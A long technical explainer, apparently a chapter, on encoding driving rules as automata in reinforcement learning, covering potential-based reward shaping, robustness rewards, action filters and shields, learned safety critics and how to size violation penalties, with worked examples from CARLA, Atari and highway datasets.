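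Because Loose Turn resets after a violation, the refund of 0.901 arrives on the next step even if the agent steers the wrong way again. An agent that doesn't see the automaton's state may attribute the refund to that second wrong turn. If the engineer removes the reset, the penalty for another wrong turn is 1 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.99, and the agent gets the refund only when it stops steering the wrong way.

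### Why the best policy stays the same

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It follows from adding up the potential terms over an episode. For an episode of T steps that passes through the automaton states q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, the discounted terms, leaving out β, are

(γΦ(q₁) − Φ(q₀)) + γ(γΦ(q₂) − Φ(q₁)) + γ²(γΦ(q₃) − Φ(q₂)) + …

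The first bracket contains γΦ(q₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(q₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(q₂) and every later term except the last. The sum is therefore

γᵀΦ(q_T) − Φ(q₀)

If the drive continues indefinitely, γᵀ shrinks to 0 and only −Φ(q₀) remains. This number depends on the start state, which no policy can influence. Since the program subtracts the cost, every policy's return rises by the same amount, λβΦ(q₀), so the best policy doesn't change.

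The argument also works from the middle of a drive. From any environment state s and automaton state q, the expected return of every action rises by λβΦ(q). This amount doesn't depend on the action, so the best action stays the same.

"Best" here means best under the reward that already includes the sparse penalty. The potential terms preserve the engineer's intended change, but they can't enforce a rule on their own. If the engineer removed G and kept only the potential terms, the best policy would be the one that is best under the environment's original reward, even if it violates the rule.

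Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except rescaling it or adding a constant, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known faults in shaped rewards to terms that were not differences of potentials. In a case Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles to collect the reward repeatedly.

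A driving rule can create the same loop. Suppose the program gives a reward of 0.4 for leaving Loose Turn's warning state but no penalty for entering it. A car that alternates between steering slightly the wrong way and steering straight then gains 0.4 every two steps, or 6 in three seconds. At 10 km/h, the progress term in Bienhoff's reward adds about 8 over the same three seconds, so weaving could substantially increase the car's return. With the potential terms, entering and leaving the warning state gives the same discounted total as two steps of driving straight.

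If potential terms don't change the best policy, they can help only by letting the agent find it faster. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by Wiewiora showed that an agent with these terms makes the same updates as one that receives only the sparse penalty but starts with different estimates of future reward. In the example with λ = 1, those estimates would be −0.1 in the start state, −0.5 in a warning state and −1 in a violation state. The result is for agents that learn a value for each action, so it doesn't directly cover Bienhoff's A2C agent.

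### Conditions for the guarantee

The potential must depend only on the joint state (s, q), and the agent should observe q. If it doesn't, the shaping terms still cancel over a whole drive, so they don't change the ranking of its possible policies. But the individual terms look as random to the agent as the sparse penalty does. For example, driving straight gives a shaping reward of 0.401 from a warning state but only 0.001 from the start state.

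Real episodes end, which leaves the term γᵀΦ(q_T) in the return. If an episode ends after 100 steps, this term subtracts 0.366 in a violation state and 0.037 in the start state. If it ends in the start state after 500 steps, the term subtracts less than 0.001. The return therefore depends slightly on where and when the episode ends, and the agent gains a little by delaying the end. To prevent this, the program can set Φ to 0 after the last step, whether the car has arrived, collided or run out of time. A car that arrives straight from a warning state then gets its full 0.5 back.

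The potential must also stay fixed during an episode. Suppose a car enters a warning state whose Φ is 0.5 and receives a penalty of 0.395. If the program then raises that Φ to 0.8, the car receives a reward of 0.701 for leaving the state, so it gains about 0.3 just by entering and leaving. Quint and colleagues avoid this by updating their estimates only between episodes.

Updating Φ between episodes still changes the rewards the agent learns from. As the agent learns to correct slight wrong turns, the expected time to a violation grows and Φ falls in the warning states, so old estimates of future reward become outdated. Agents that learn from stored experience have an additional problem, because each stored reward contains the potentials from the time of storage. The program can instead store the two automaton states and recalculate the shaping term whenever it reuses the step.

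### Evidence on dense shaping

Bienhoff describes both forms of the penalty but used only the sparse one in CARLA. His results therefore can't show whether dense shaping would have reduced collisions further.

Quint and colleagues compared the two forms elsewhere, with mixed results. In Safety Gym, dense shaping improved the return for a given number of violations only when the penalties were small, and with small penalties the robots earned high returns but also broke the rule often.

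For Atari, they tested eight combinations of game and rule and reported which settings gave the fewest violations and which gave the highest reward for each. Dense shaping was used in three of the eight settings with the fewest violations and in three of the eight with the highest reward. In one of the three cases with the fewest violations, even an agent without a penalty committed none, so that case is little evidence that dense shaping reduces violations.

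The clearest success is the Breakout rule that keeps the paddle near the ball. The agent with dense shaping committed 6.15 violations per 100 steps, compared with 13.40 for an agent without the rule, and its average score was 315 rather than 272. It also saw the automaton's state, so dense shaping may not explain the whole gain. By contrast, the highest-scoring agent under Breakout's dithering rule used dense shaping but committed 0.11 violations per 100 steps, almost as many as the 0.12 without the rule. An agent with a sparse penalty a fifth as large committed 0.0008 per 100 steps, although it scored less.

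A potential that depends only on the automaton's state also gives little guidance while that state stays the same. In the stop-sign rule, a car approaching at 7 m/s spends four seconds, or 40 steps, in the state "stop due" before it reaches the last 2 metres. If Φ is 0.5 there, the penalty at each step is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, whether the car brakes or accelerates. The theorem allows Φ to depend on speed and distance as well, but the engineer then needs a measure of danger that uses them.

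### Rewarding the margin by which a car keeps a rule

Robustness, or how far a car is from breaking a rule, is one such measure. For a speed limit of 30 m/s, it is 30 minus the car's speed, so 25 m/s gives 5 and 32 m/s gives −2. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two values, or the larger if they are joined with "or". For a condition that must always hold, robustness is the lowest value over the period.

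Huang and colleagues used robustness as a reward for three rules on German interstates:

- The car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
- It must be in the rightmost lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign.
- It must not drive faster than the traffic in the lanes to its left, except slightly faster than slow or queuing traffic.

Their system trains a critic, a neural network that predicts the total future reward from a given situation. In ordinary actor-critic training, a second network chooses the actions. Huang and colleagues replaced that network with a conventional motion planner. Every half second, the planner generates possible two-second trajectories, discards those that are physically impossible or would cause a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost. A higher predicted reward lowers a trajectory's cost. The critic is meant to let the planner account for events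 beyond its two-second horizon. Without the critic, the planner may keep overtaking a truck until it is too late to return to the right lane before the sign.

The reward weights robustness by 10 and progress towards the destination by 8. Without the progress term, the predicted future reward fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained to collect it. Huang and colleagues trained on each rule separately for 20,000 steps, using 100 scenarios from highD, a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drones above German highways. They added a no-overtaking sign to each scenario because the recordings contained none.

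With a sign at the 300-metre mark, the critic's prediction started to fall at about 230 metres, while the plain robustness score changed at 250 metres. The prediction also fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs more time to move over. But the critic received the distance to signs up to 100 metres away, whereas the robustness score had a detection range of only 50 metres. A planner without a critic might have done as well or better with a 100-metre detection range.

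Huang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the planner without learning, but they don't report how many violations either planner committed. Their evidence consists of maps of predicted rewards and measures of training. For the safe-distance rule, the critic's predictions eventually explained about 90% of the variation in returns, but the average reward per episode dropped from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. These figures don't show that the car learned to keep a safer distance. For the rule about traffic on the left, the critic's predictions remained unstable.

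Using robustness directly as a reward also changes the best policy in a way that a violation penalty does not. If the safe gap is 25 metres, a car 80 metres behind the next vehicle scores 55 and a car 30 metres behind scores 5, although both obey the law. The progress term then has to prevent the agent from falling further and further back.

### Penalties from a verified model of the car

Qian and Mitsch address this excess caution in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* by using the score only when the car breaks the rule. A hybrid-system model combines discrete decisions, such as whether to brake, with equations for continuous motion. Qian and Mitsch adapted a model of a train protection system to a simulated car that must drive as fast as possible within changing speed limits. They used proof software to turn the model into a formula that a program can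 check quickly at every step.

The formula allows acceleration below the current limit and forbids it above the limit. When the next limit is too close, it requires full braking. The minimum distance is

S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

where v is the car's speed, d is the next limit, A and B are the maximum acceleration and braking, and ε is the time between decisions. In the experiment, A and B were 3 m/s² and ε was 0.1 seconds. A car at 80 km/h that approaches a 40 km/h zone needs about 62 metres to brake, and the second part of the formula adds 4.5 metres for the delay before its next decision. The penalty can therefore begin 66 metres before the new limit, whereas an automaton that reads only "speeding" or "not speeding" would detect nothing until the car had entered the zone.

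The formula's score mixes different units. A car that is 1 metre past its braking point and still coasting misses one condition by 1 metre and another by 3 m/s². The program takes the higher of −1 and −3, which is −1, even though metres and m/s² aren't comparable. Qian and Mitsch therefore rescale parts of the score. One option is to cube negative values, which turns −2 into −8 but weakens −0.5 to −0.125. Their scaling for speed avoids this weakening by taking the cube root of small excesses, so −0.5 becomes −0.79.

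They trained agents with the score as a penalty, a rescaled penalty or a potential. They also used two versions of the rule. In the ordinary version, the car has to meet a new limit by the start of its zone. In the other, the car only has to meet it by the end. They chose this second version to show that the model could influence behaviour.

| Reward | Limit applies by | Training epochs until reward levelled off | Result |
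|---|---|---|---|
| Original handwritten reward | n/a | 3,000 | Drove closest to the limit |
| Penalty | Start of zone | 1,250 | Some agents sped when the next limit was lower |
| Penalty | End of zone | 1,750 | Kept the rule |
| Rescaled penalty | End of zone | 3,000 | Broke the rule on entering the 40 km/h zone |
| Potential | End of zone | 2,250 | Kept the rule |

The agents with the new rewards generally left a larger margin below the limit. Most of them also trained in fewer epochs than the original agent, but Qian and Mitsch gave the original agent a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The two agents that obeyed the rule were tested on its lenient version, which allows a car to enter a 40 km/h zone too fast as long as it slows down before the end.

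The potential version doesn't fully meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem because Qian and Mitsch set γ to 1 in the shaping term. If the agent uses a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping terms don't cancel completely, and about 1% of the score remains as an ordinary reward at each step. Qian and Mitsch also describe replacing the original speeding penalty with the new term. If the shaping terms cancelled exactly, any lasting penalty for speeding would have to come from the other reward terms.

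### Learning a reward from ranked drives

Engineers still have to choose numbers for penalties, potentials and scores. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with *RLAF* ("reinforcement learning from automaton feedback"). It uses the automaton only to rank trajectories in pairs, then learns a reward that agrees with the rankings.

The basic score for a trajectory is

score = w_s × subgoals completed in order − w_d × distance to the next subgoal

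with w_s much larger than w_d. Take a drive with two subgoals, to stop at a line and then reach a point beyond it. Car A has stopped and is 10 metres from the point, while car B is still 2 metres before the line. With weights of 100 and 1, A scores 90 and B scores −2, so the program prefers A. Any other weights that produce the same order have the same effect on training.

A reward model then assigns a reward to each step, based on the environment state, the automaton state and the action. Training adjusts the model to reduce the following loss for each pair:

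loss = max(0, m − (total reward of preferred trajectory − total reward of other trajectory))

If the required margin m is 1 and the model gives A a total of 3.0 and B a total of 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches 0 once A's total is at least 1 higher than B's. In the static version, the program ranks random trajectories, learns the reward once and then trains the agent. In the dynamic version, it repeatedly ranks the agent's latest trajectories and updates the reward.

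Alinejad and colleagues tested the method on four small grid worlds, a hill-driving task with limited energy and a simulated warehouse robot. The dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the grid worlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two. In the hill and warehouse tasks, both versions beat all the alternatives, including a reward machine that gave 1 for each step of progress and deducted 0.1 for each action. The comparison used only those reward values, so a better-tuned reward machine might have done as well.

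They also tested a score based on how valuable each automaton transition had been to an agent in a simpler environment. They scored 200 partial trajectories in one grid world and let a trained agent continue from the end of each. The agent completed the task in 94% of attempts after high-scoring trajectories and 73% after low-scoring ones. This supports using the score to rank progress towards a goal.

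The method would need changes for rules such as Dithering, which have no subgoals. An engineer could rank drives by their number of violations, but the ranking must also account for whether the car reached its destination. Someone then has to decide whether a fast drive with one violation is better than a slow one with none, which is the same trade-off λ expresses.

Rankings also contain less information than numbers. Suppose a fast legal drive ranks above a slow legal drive, which ranks above a drive with a violation. One policy always produces the slow legal drive, and another produces the fast legal drive half the time and the drive with a violation the other half. The ranking doesn't determine which policy is better, because that depends on how much worse a violation is than a slow drive.

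Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the learned total reward is numerically close to the true one for most trajectories. The loss doesn't ensure this. If the true totals for two drives are 1 and 2, a model that gives them 10 and 20 still has a loss of 0. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, but the CARLA agent doesn't.

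## Blocking actions that would break a rule

An automaton can also enforce a rule as a hard constraint by blocking any action that would break it. Looking one step ahead is enough for steering rules. A rule about stopping requires a model of how the car brakes, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. Quint and colleagues tested one-step blocking in Atari games in 2020. Bienhoff used only penalties in CARLA, so his results can't show how well blocking would work there.

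### The one-step filter

At each time step, the filter does the following:

1. It ranks the agent's actions from most to least preferred.
2. It takes the highest-ranked action and computes its token with the translation function.
3. It looks up the state that the automaton would reach on that token, without moving the automaton yet.
4. If that state is a violation, it returns to step 2 with the next action in the ranking.
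5. Otherwise the car carries out the action and the automaton moves to its new state.

Quint and colleagues used this filter with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of every action, giving a ranking. Bienhoff's network outputs action probabilities instead. A program could rank the actions by probability, or set the probabilities of actions that would break a rule to zero and sample from the rest.

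The filter needs at most 49 table lookups per step in CARLA, and only seven for Dithering, because the pedals don't affect that rule's tokens. The filter works only if the program can compute the token before the car acts. Steering rules meet this condition. The stop-sign tokens depend on where the car will be after the action, so the program has to predict that position.

### A comfort rule that delays a swerve

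With the corrected Dithering table, the filter removes these steering values:

| Automaton state | Steering values removed | Values left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7 |
| 1 | −1 | 6 |
| 2 | −1, −0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | −1, −0.5, −0.25 | 4 |

The negative states mirror the positive ones. The violation states, −4 and 4, can no longer occur.

Suppose the car is in state 3 when a pedestrian steps off the right-hand kerb. The filter removes every leftward steering value, so the car must steer straight for one step before it can turn sharply left. A step lasts 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 1 metre. With a penalty instead of a filter, the agent could swerve at once, at a lower reward.

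The car can be in state 3 without turning sharply. The commands slight right, slight left, slight right also lead there, and the filter then blocks even a slight left.

Closing the loophole in Dithering lengthens the delay. If a straight command moves the automaton only one step towards 0, the car needs three straight steps before a sharp left, or two steps if it first eases to a slight right. At 10 m/s, the car travels 2 to 3 metres in that time. The error in the printed table would also matter more, because in state −2 the filter would forbid easing from a moderate left to a slight left, although it would allow a slight right.

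Strict Turn has a similar problem. During a left turn, the filter would allow only the left and straight steering values, so a car that had turned too tightly could straighten its wheels but not steer right, away from the inside kerb.

An engineer could switch such a filter off near obstacles, but the obstacle detector would then have to work when an error is most dangerous. For rules about comfort or style, it is safer to penalize violations than to block actions.

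### When one step is too late

A car travelling at 10 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is 5 metres from a stop line, it will cross the line at about 7 m/s even under full braking.

A one-step filter checks only the next time step, so it doesn't detect that the car is already too close to the line to stop. The car moves about 1 metre in the next tenth of a second, which isn't enough to cross the line whatever action it takes, so the filter permits even full throttle. Once the car is half a metre from the line, it would travel 0.98 metres in the next step even under full braking, so every action breaks the rule.

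A better test is whether the car could still stop after the action. The table shows the results of this test at 10 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s².

| Action | Distance covered in 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Distance then needed to stop | Permitted if the line is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle | 1.02 m | 10.3 m/s | 10.61 m | 11.62 m away |
| Coasting | 1.00 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.00 m | 11.00 m away |
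| Full braking | 0.98 m | 9.5 m/s | 9.03 m | 10.00 m away |

The formula that Qian and Mitsch used for speed limits gives the same 11.62 metres. Before the car breaks any rule, the filter now removes full throttle and then coasting, leaving only the brake.

### Computing the safe states in advance

Shielding extends this calculation to rules and environments that have no simple formula. The designer supplies one automaton for the rule and another, called the abstraction, for how the environment can behave. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two into a game. At each turn, the environment picks any observation the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. A program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. The resulting shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in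 this region.

A small example shows how a program can find the region. Distance is in cells and speed is in cells per step. At each step the car slows down by 1, keeps its speed or speeds up by 1, to a maximum of 3, and then moves at its new speed. It may stop on the line, at distance 0, but must not pass it.

- Round 1 removes the states in which every action crosses the line. These are speed 3 at distance 0 or 1, and speed 2 at distance 0.
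- Round 2 removes speed 3 at distance 2. Braking takes the car to the line at speed 2, a state that round 1 removed, and the other actions cross the line.
- Round 3 finds nothing more to remove, so the search ends.

A car at speed 3 must therefore be at least 3 cells from the line. At distance 2, a one-step filter would still permit braking, because the car would reach the line without crossing it, but it would cross on the next step.

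Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example in which the rule also concerns a sequence of actions. A valve fills a 100-litre tank, which must never overflow or run dry. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the highest safe level is 99. Neither the valve rule nor the rule against overflowing would require this limit on its own.

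The shield provably always leaves at least one action permitted, provided that the system starts in the winning region and the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. It also provably forbids an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation.

Rules that concern only the agent's own actions don't need an abstraction. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a certain action in three consecutive states. An automaton can count consecutive choices of that action, and a one-step filter can block the third as long as another action is available.

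Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on a simple simulated car that had to drive clockwise around a block. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

It was easy to keep the car safe in this task. The car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels leave ample room to avoid a wall, and the walls don't move. In traffic, the abstraction must include everything that other drivers might do. If it allows them too many possible behaviors, the shield may forbid nearly all useful driving.

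### When the model is wrong

Suppose the abstraction assumes braking of 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the car achieves only 3 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop. If the shield first forces it to brake 10 metres before the line, it crosses at 6.3 m/s. An abstraction that assumes 3 m/s² would be safe on both surfaces, but it would make the car brake earlier than necessary on a dry road.

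The shield may also stop blocking actions after an observation that contradicts the abstraction. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so such an observation counts as a win for the agent and the shield then permits every action. A real car would need a separate response to this case, such as slowing down.

### Empty action sets and continuous steering

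Several rules together can forbid every action, even if each rule alone permits some. For example, a comfort rule might limit braking to 3 m/s² when stopping at a stop sign requires 5 m/s². Bienhoff's three rules can't conflict this way, because all of them permit steering straight. In general, the engineer has to decide which rule the program drops first, or compute one winning region for all the rules together.

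If every action is blocked, the program needs a fallback. Quint and colleagues suggest a fallback policy already known to be safe, but they never needed one in their experiments. Full braking is an obvious choice for a car, although it may cause a rear-end collision. In the highway system of Yan and colleagues, the car keeps its current speed instead.

The one-step filter depends on a ranking of actions, but a network with continuous steering outputs only a single value, such as −0.4. If that value is forbidden, the program can use the nearest permitted value, which is 0 in Dithering's state 3.

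For rules about position, Quint and colleagues point to a method by Dalal and co-authors that corrects each action using a linear approximation of its effect. Suppose a model predicts that the car will be 0.3 − 0.5a metres from the right lane edge after steering value a, and the rule requires at least 0.1 metres. The largest permitted value is a = 0.4, so the program changes a command of 0.7 to 0.4.

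This approach can fail if the permitted values have a gap. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the car may be able to pass it on the left or right but not continue straight. The nearest permitted value then jumps from one side to the other as the network's output crosses the middle.

### What the agent learns from a blocked action

If the agent chooses to steer left and the filter makes the car drive straight, the learning algorithm has to assign the reward to one of the two actions. Alshiekh and colleagues write that the program can either penalize the blocked action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the filter must stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose forbidden actions.

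The proof that learning still converges generally requires the agent to observe the shield's state. It also requires the rule for choosing replacement actions to stay fixed during training. With Q-learning, the program should leave out blocked actions when it estimates the value of the next state, or the estimates will include rewards that the car can never collect.

Policy-gradient methods such as A2C need more care because the filter changes how often the car carries out each action. These methods raise or lower an action's probability according to the reward that followed, and the size of the change depends on how likely the policy was to choose that action.

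Suppose a policy steers left with probability 0.5, straight with 0.3 and right with 0.2. The filter blocks steering left and substitutes driving straight. Driving straight earns a reward of 0.8 and steering right earns 1, so the agent should learn to prefer steering right. The table shows the average change in the network's preference for each action, before scaling by the learning rate.

| How the program assigns the reward | Left | Straight | Right |
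|---|---|---|---|
| To the action carried out, with the original probabilities | −0.420 | +0.388 | +0.032 |
| To the action the agent chose | −0.020 | −0.012 | +0.032 |
| To the action carried out, after removing left and rescaling the others to 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | −0.048 | +0.048 |

Using the original probabilities for the action carried out mainly reinforces driving straight, the worse choice, because the filter makes the car do it so often. A2C reduces this error by subtracting the reward its critic predicts. If the critic predicts the true average of 0.84, the preference for driving straight falls, as it should. If it predicts less than about 0.71, driving straight still gains more than going right. The other two methods don't need an accurate critic for their updates to have the correct direction on average.

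Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by training a separate network for each reduced set of actions.

### Blocking in Atari games

Quint and colleagues compared DQN agents that had the filter on during training, after training, or both. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and tested it for 100,000. The actuation rules forbid moving in the same direction four times in a row. The paddle-ball rule keeps the paddle near the ball, and the danger-zone rule keeps the player's ship away from bullets.

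| Game and rule | Score, no filter | Score, both | Score, use only | Score, training only | Violations per 100 steps, no filter | Violations per 100 steps, training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, actuation | 272 | 302 | 315 | 320 | 13.59 | 0.092 |
| Breakout, dithering | 272 | 295 | 275 | 277 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Breakout, paddle-ball | 272 | 218 | 229 | 282 | 13.40 | 0.11 |
| Seaquest, actuation | 2,250 | 1,927 | 1,896 | 1,900 | 9.74 | 8.30 |
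| Seaquest, dithering | 2,250 | 2,285 | 2,268 | 2,256 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders, actuation | 605 | 587 | 583 | 583 | 10.88 | 14.62 |
| Space Invaders, danger zone | 605 | 614 | 614 | 734 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 605 | 627 | 627 | 624 | 0.53 | 0.008 |

No agent broke a rule while the filter was on. Under the paddle-ball rule, the agent that had the filter only during training learned to stay near the ball on its own. With the filter off, it broke the rule about once in 900 steps and scored 282. The agent that kept the filter after training scored 218. The few moves the filter blocks may therefore be among the most valuable, as when a car has to swerve. But Quint and colleagues chose the best-scoring settings separately for each case, so the agents may also differ in other ways.

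Training with a filter doesn't reliably teach the agent the rule. After the filter was removed, the agent trained with it on the Space Invaders actuation rule committed more violations than an agent trained without one. During filtered training, an agent can choose a forbidden action without experiencing its consequences.

Quint and colleagues report a slight trend in favour of using the filter in training as well as in use. Agents with the filter in both scored higher in five of the eight cases, but never by more than the larger of the two reported spreads. The danger-zone result is also hard to interpret. Agents run without the filter recorded no violations, so the filter should have had nothing to block, yet the score was 120 points higher without it. Different settings or training runs probably explain the gap.

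### Why a penalty may not prevent rare crashes

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that no penalty can make a learned driver safe enough, because crashes are too rare. In their example, the reward for a manoeuvre such as overtaking is between −1 and 1 if it ends without a crash and −r if it ends in one. If a crash has probability p, crashes lower the average reward by pr.

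Suppose a reckless policy gets 1 more unit of reward per manoeuvre than a cautious one, and the engineer wants the agent to reject the reckless policy if p is above one in a billion. The penalty r must then be at least 1/p, or a billion.

Such a penalty makes the reward extremely variable. The variance is the average of the squared reward minus the square of the average reward. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the average square, and the average reward lies within pr + (1 − p) of zero, so

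variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When r is 1/p and p is small, pr² equals 1/p and the subtracted term is only about 4. The table uses 1/p as the variance and shows how many manoeuvres the agent needs to estimate its average reward with a standard error of 0.1.

| Crash probability p | Smallest penalty r | Approximate variance | Manoeuvres needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
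| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 100 billion |

On average, a billion manoeuvres pass before the first crash. At 25 seconds each, the length of the merging task in the paper, that is almost 800 years of driving. Nearly every batch of training data therefore contains no crash, so the agent learns nothing about the danger. When a crash occurs, the update is about a billion times larger than usual. Subtracting a predicted reward doesn't help, because the program has to estimate it from the same data.

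Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore take safety out of the reward. A learned policy sets the car's goals, which are its target speed, its position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A conventional planner then looks for the trajectory that best fits these goals while obeying hard constraints. These constraints require the car to stay on the road and to keep away from where other vehicles are predicted to be at about the same time.

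This depends on correct predictions, just as a shield depends on its abstraction. The planner in the paper's demonstration looked only one second ahead, while the cars drove at about 16 m/s. With braking of 5 m/s², a car needs 3.2 seconds to stop from that speed. A one-second trajectory can therefore satisfy every constraint and still end where a crash is unavoidable, unless the planner checks that the car could stop afterwards. The demonstration used proprietary software, and the paper reports no collision rates from it.

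The variance argument is sound under its assumptions, but these only partly apply to automaton penalties. These penalties apply to behaviour that precedes crashes, and this behaviour can be common. If an agent steers the wrong way in 10% of its turns, a penalty of 1 adds a variance of only 0.09. The penalty helps only if wrong-way steering leads to crashes, and it does nothing about crashes with other causes. A simulator can also start episodes in dangerous situations, so that crashes occur far more often than on the road.

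The argument applies to making a good driver extremely safe, which is also where hard constraints can help most. Bienhoff's agents were far from good enough to face this problem, because they crashed in about half of their test episodes.

### Learning which actions to block

Manganaris and colleagues note that shields typically require a discrete abstraction or known dynamics. Their method, Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), instead learns from experience which actions to block. Each automaton state has a condition that the robot must meet, such as staying out of a certain area until it reaches a goal. The safety score is the condition's robustness, which is negative when the robot violates the condition.

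One network estimates the future reward of each action, and another estimates the lowest safety score that will follow it. The agent considers only actions whose estimated lowest score is above 0 and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. A car 5 metres from a stop line at 10 m/s would have a positive score now, but a well-trained network would predict that the score will become negative.

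The safety network learns from the target

y = γ_c min(c, Q_c) + (1 − γ_c)c

where c is the current safety score, Q_c is the network's estimate for the next step, and γ_c is a discount factor that rises towards 1 during training. Suppose c is 0.5 and Q_c is −0.1. With γ_c = 0.5, the target is 0.2 and the action counts as safe. With γ_c = 0.99, it is −0.094 and the agent rejects the action. The estimates therefore cover only the near future at first and extend further as training continues.

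Manganaris and colleagues compared predicting whether a violation will occur at all with the usual approach of predicting the total future cost. On tasks with safety conditions, the average success rate was 75.4% when they predicted violations and 4.6% when they predicted total cost. Apparently, it is much easier to learn to predict whether a violation will occur.

The ACQL experiments used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, not cars. When the task was to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe area, ACQL's success rates were 100%, 95% and 85%, respectively. A method that deducted 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step reached 0%, 15% and 9%. The two methods also differed in how they learned to reach goals, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of blocking alone.

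Results also varied between training runs. In a task where the unsafe area stopped mattering after the first goal, the point mass succeeded in 60% of episodes on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. Those figures are possible only if three runs succeeded in every episode and two in none.

A learned filter protects less well than a shield with a correct model because the agent has to break rules during training to learn which actions are unsafe. The threshold also applies to an average. If an action's lowest score is 0.3 in 95% of cases and −1, a violation, in the other 5%, the average is 0.235, so the agent may still choose it.

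## Choosing the size of the penalty

A penalty must be larger than the reward the agent gains by breaking the rule, but if it is too large, the car can learn to stop driving. Bienhoff recommends a value of 1 to 2 for the CARLA car. The same value has different effects across rules because the automata register violations at different rates. An engineer can also set a limit on violations and let the program adjust the penalty, or rank safety above progress. With any of these methods, a short calculation can show whether the finished reward gives the agent more for crashing than for waiting.

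### What a violation costs in metres

The CARLA reward gives 1 for each metre the car moves towards its destination. A violation therefore cancels the reward for one metre of progress when λ = 1 and for ten metres when λ = 10. At 10 km/h, the car needs 0.36 seconds to make up a penalty of 1 and 3.6 seconds to make up one of 10.

Bienhoff describes the recommended penalty of 1 to 2 as roughly 2–5% of the return of a successful episode, which implies a return of about 40 to 50. This is surprisingly low, since a 770-metre route earns about 770 for progress alone. Discounting could explain the difference. With γ = 0.99, a car that advances 0.45 metres per step and is still far from its destination has a discounted future return of about 0.45 / (1 − 0.99) = 45, however long the route is. The discounted return is also more useful for choosing λ, because the agent tries to maximize it.

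The total penalty for bad steering also depends on how often the automaton registers a violation. The table assumes ten steps per second and steering that stays bad throughout.

| Rule and behaviour | Violations per second | Cost per second, λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Turn, any wrong steering | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Loose Turn, sharp wrong steering | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
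| Loose Turn, slight wrong steering | 3.3 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |
| Dithering, changing sides at every step | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

At 10 km/h, the reward for progress is 2.8 per second. With λ = 0.1, a car can break any of the three rules continuously and still receive a positive net reward, as long as it keeps getting closer to its destination. With λ = 1, the penalty in every row exceeds the reward for progress at that speed. At 5 m/s, however, the reward for progress rises to 5 per second, which again exceeds the penalty for slight wrong steering under Loose Turn.

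Loose Turn needs λ = 2 for sharp wrong steering and λ = 3 for slight wrong steering to match the penalty under Strict Turn at λ = 1. Doubling the simulator's step rate to 20 steps per second doubles the penalty per second for continuous wrong steering under Strict Turn, but doesn't change the reward for a second of progress. Halving λ restores the balance between them.

### When the penalty is too small

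Suppose the car can take a left turn half a second faster by swinging slightly to the right for three steps beforehand. At 10 km/h, half a second gains the car about 1.4 metres of progress. Strict Turn registers three violations, so the swing lowers the total reward once λ exceeds 0.46. Loose Turn registers only one, so λ has to exceed 1.4. A penalty of 1 is therefore large enough to discourage the swing under Strict Turn but not under Loose Turn.

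Even a penalty that exceeds the gain can be too small to learn from. The return that follows an action varies with traffic, the route and the agent's later choices. If the standard deviation of that return is 5 and the penalty is 0.1, the agent needs about (5 / 0.1)² = 2,500 samples of the action before the standard error of the average return is as small as the penalty. With a penalty of 1, it needs about 25. In Bienhoff's work, a Strict Turn setting with λ = 0.1 raised collisions above the baseline. Bienhoff gives a similar explanation, that the penalty affected learning but was too weak to guide the agent towards safe actions.

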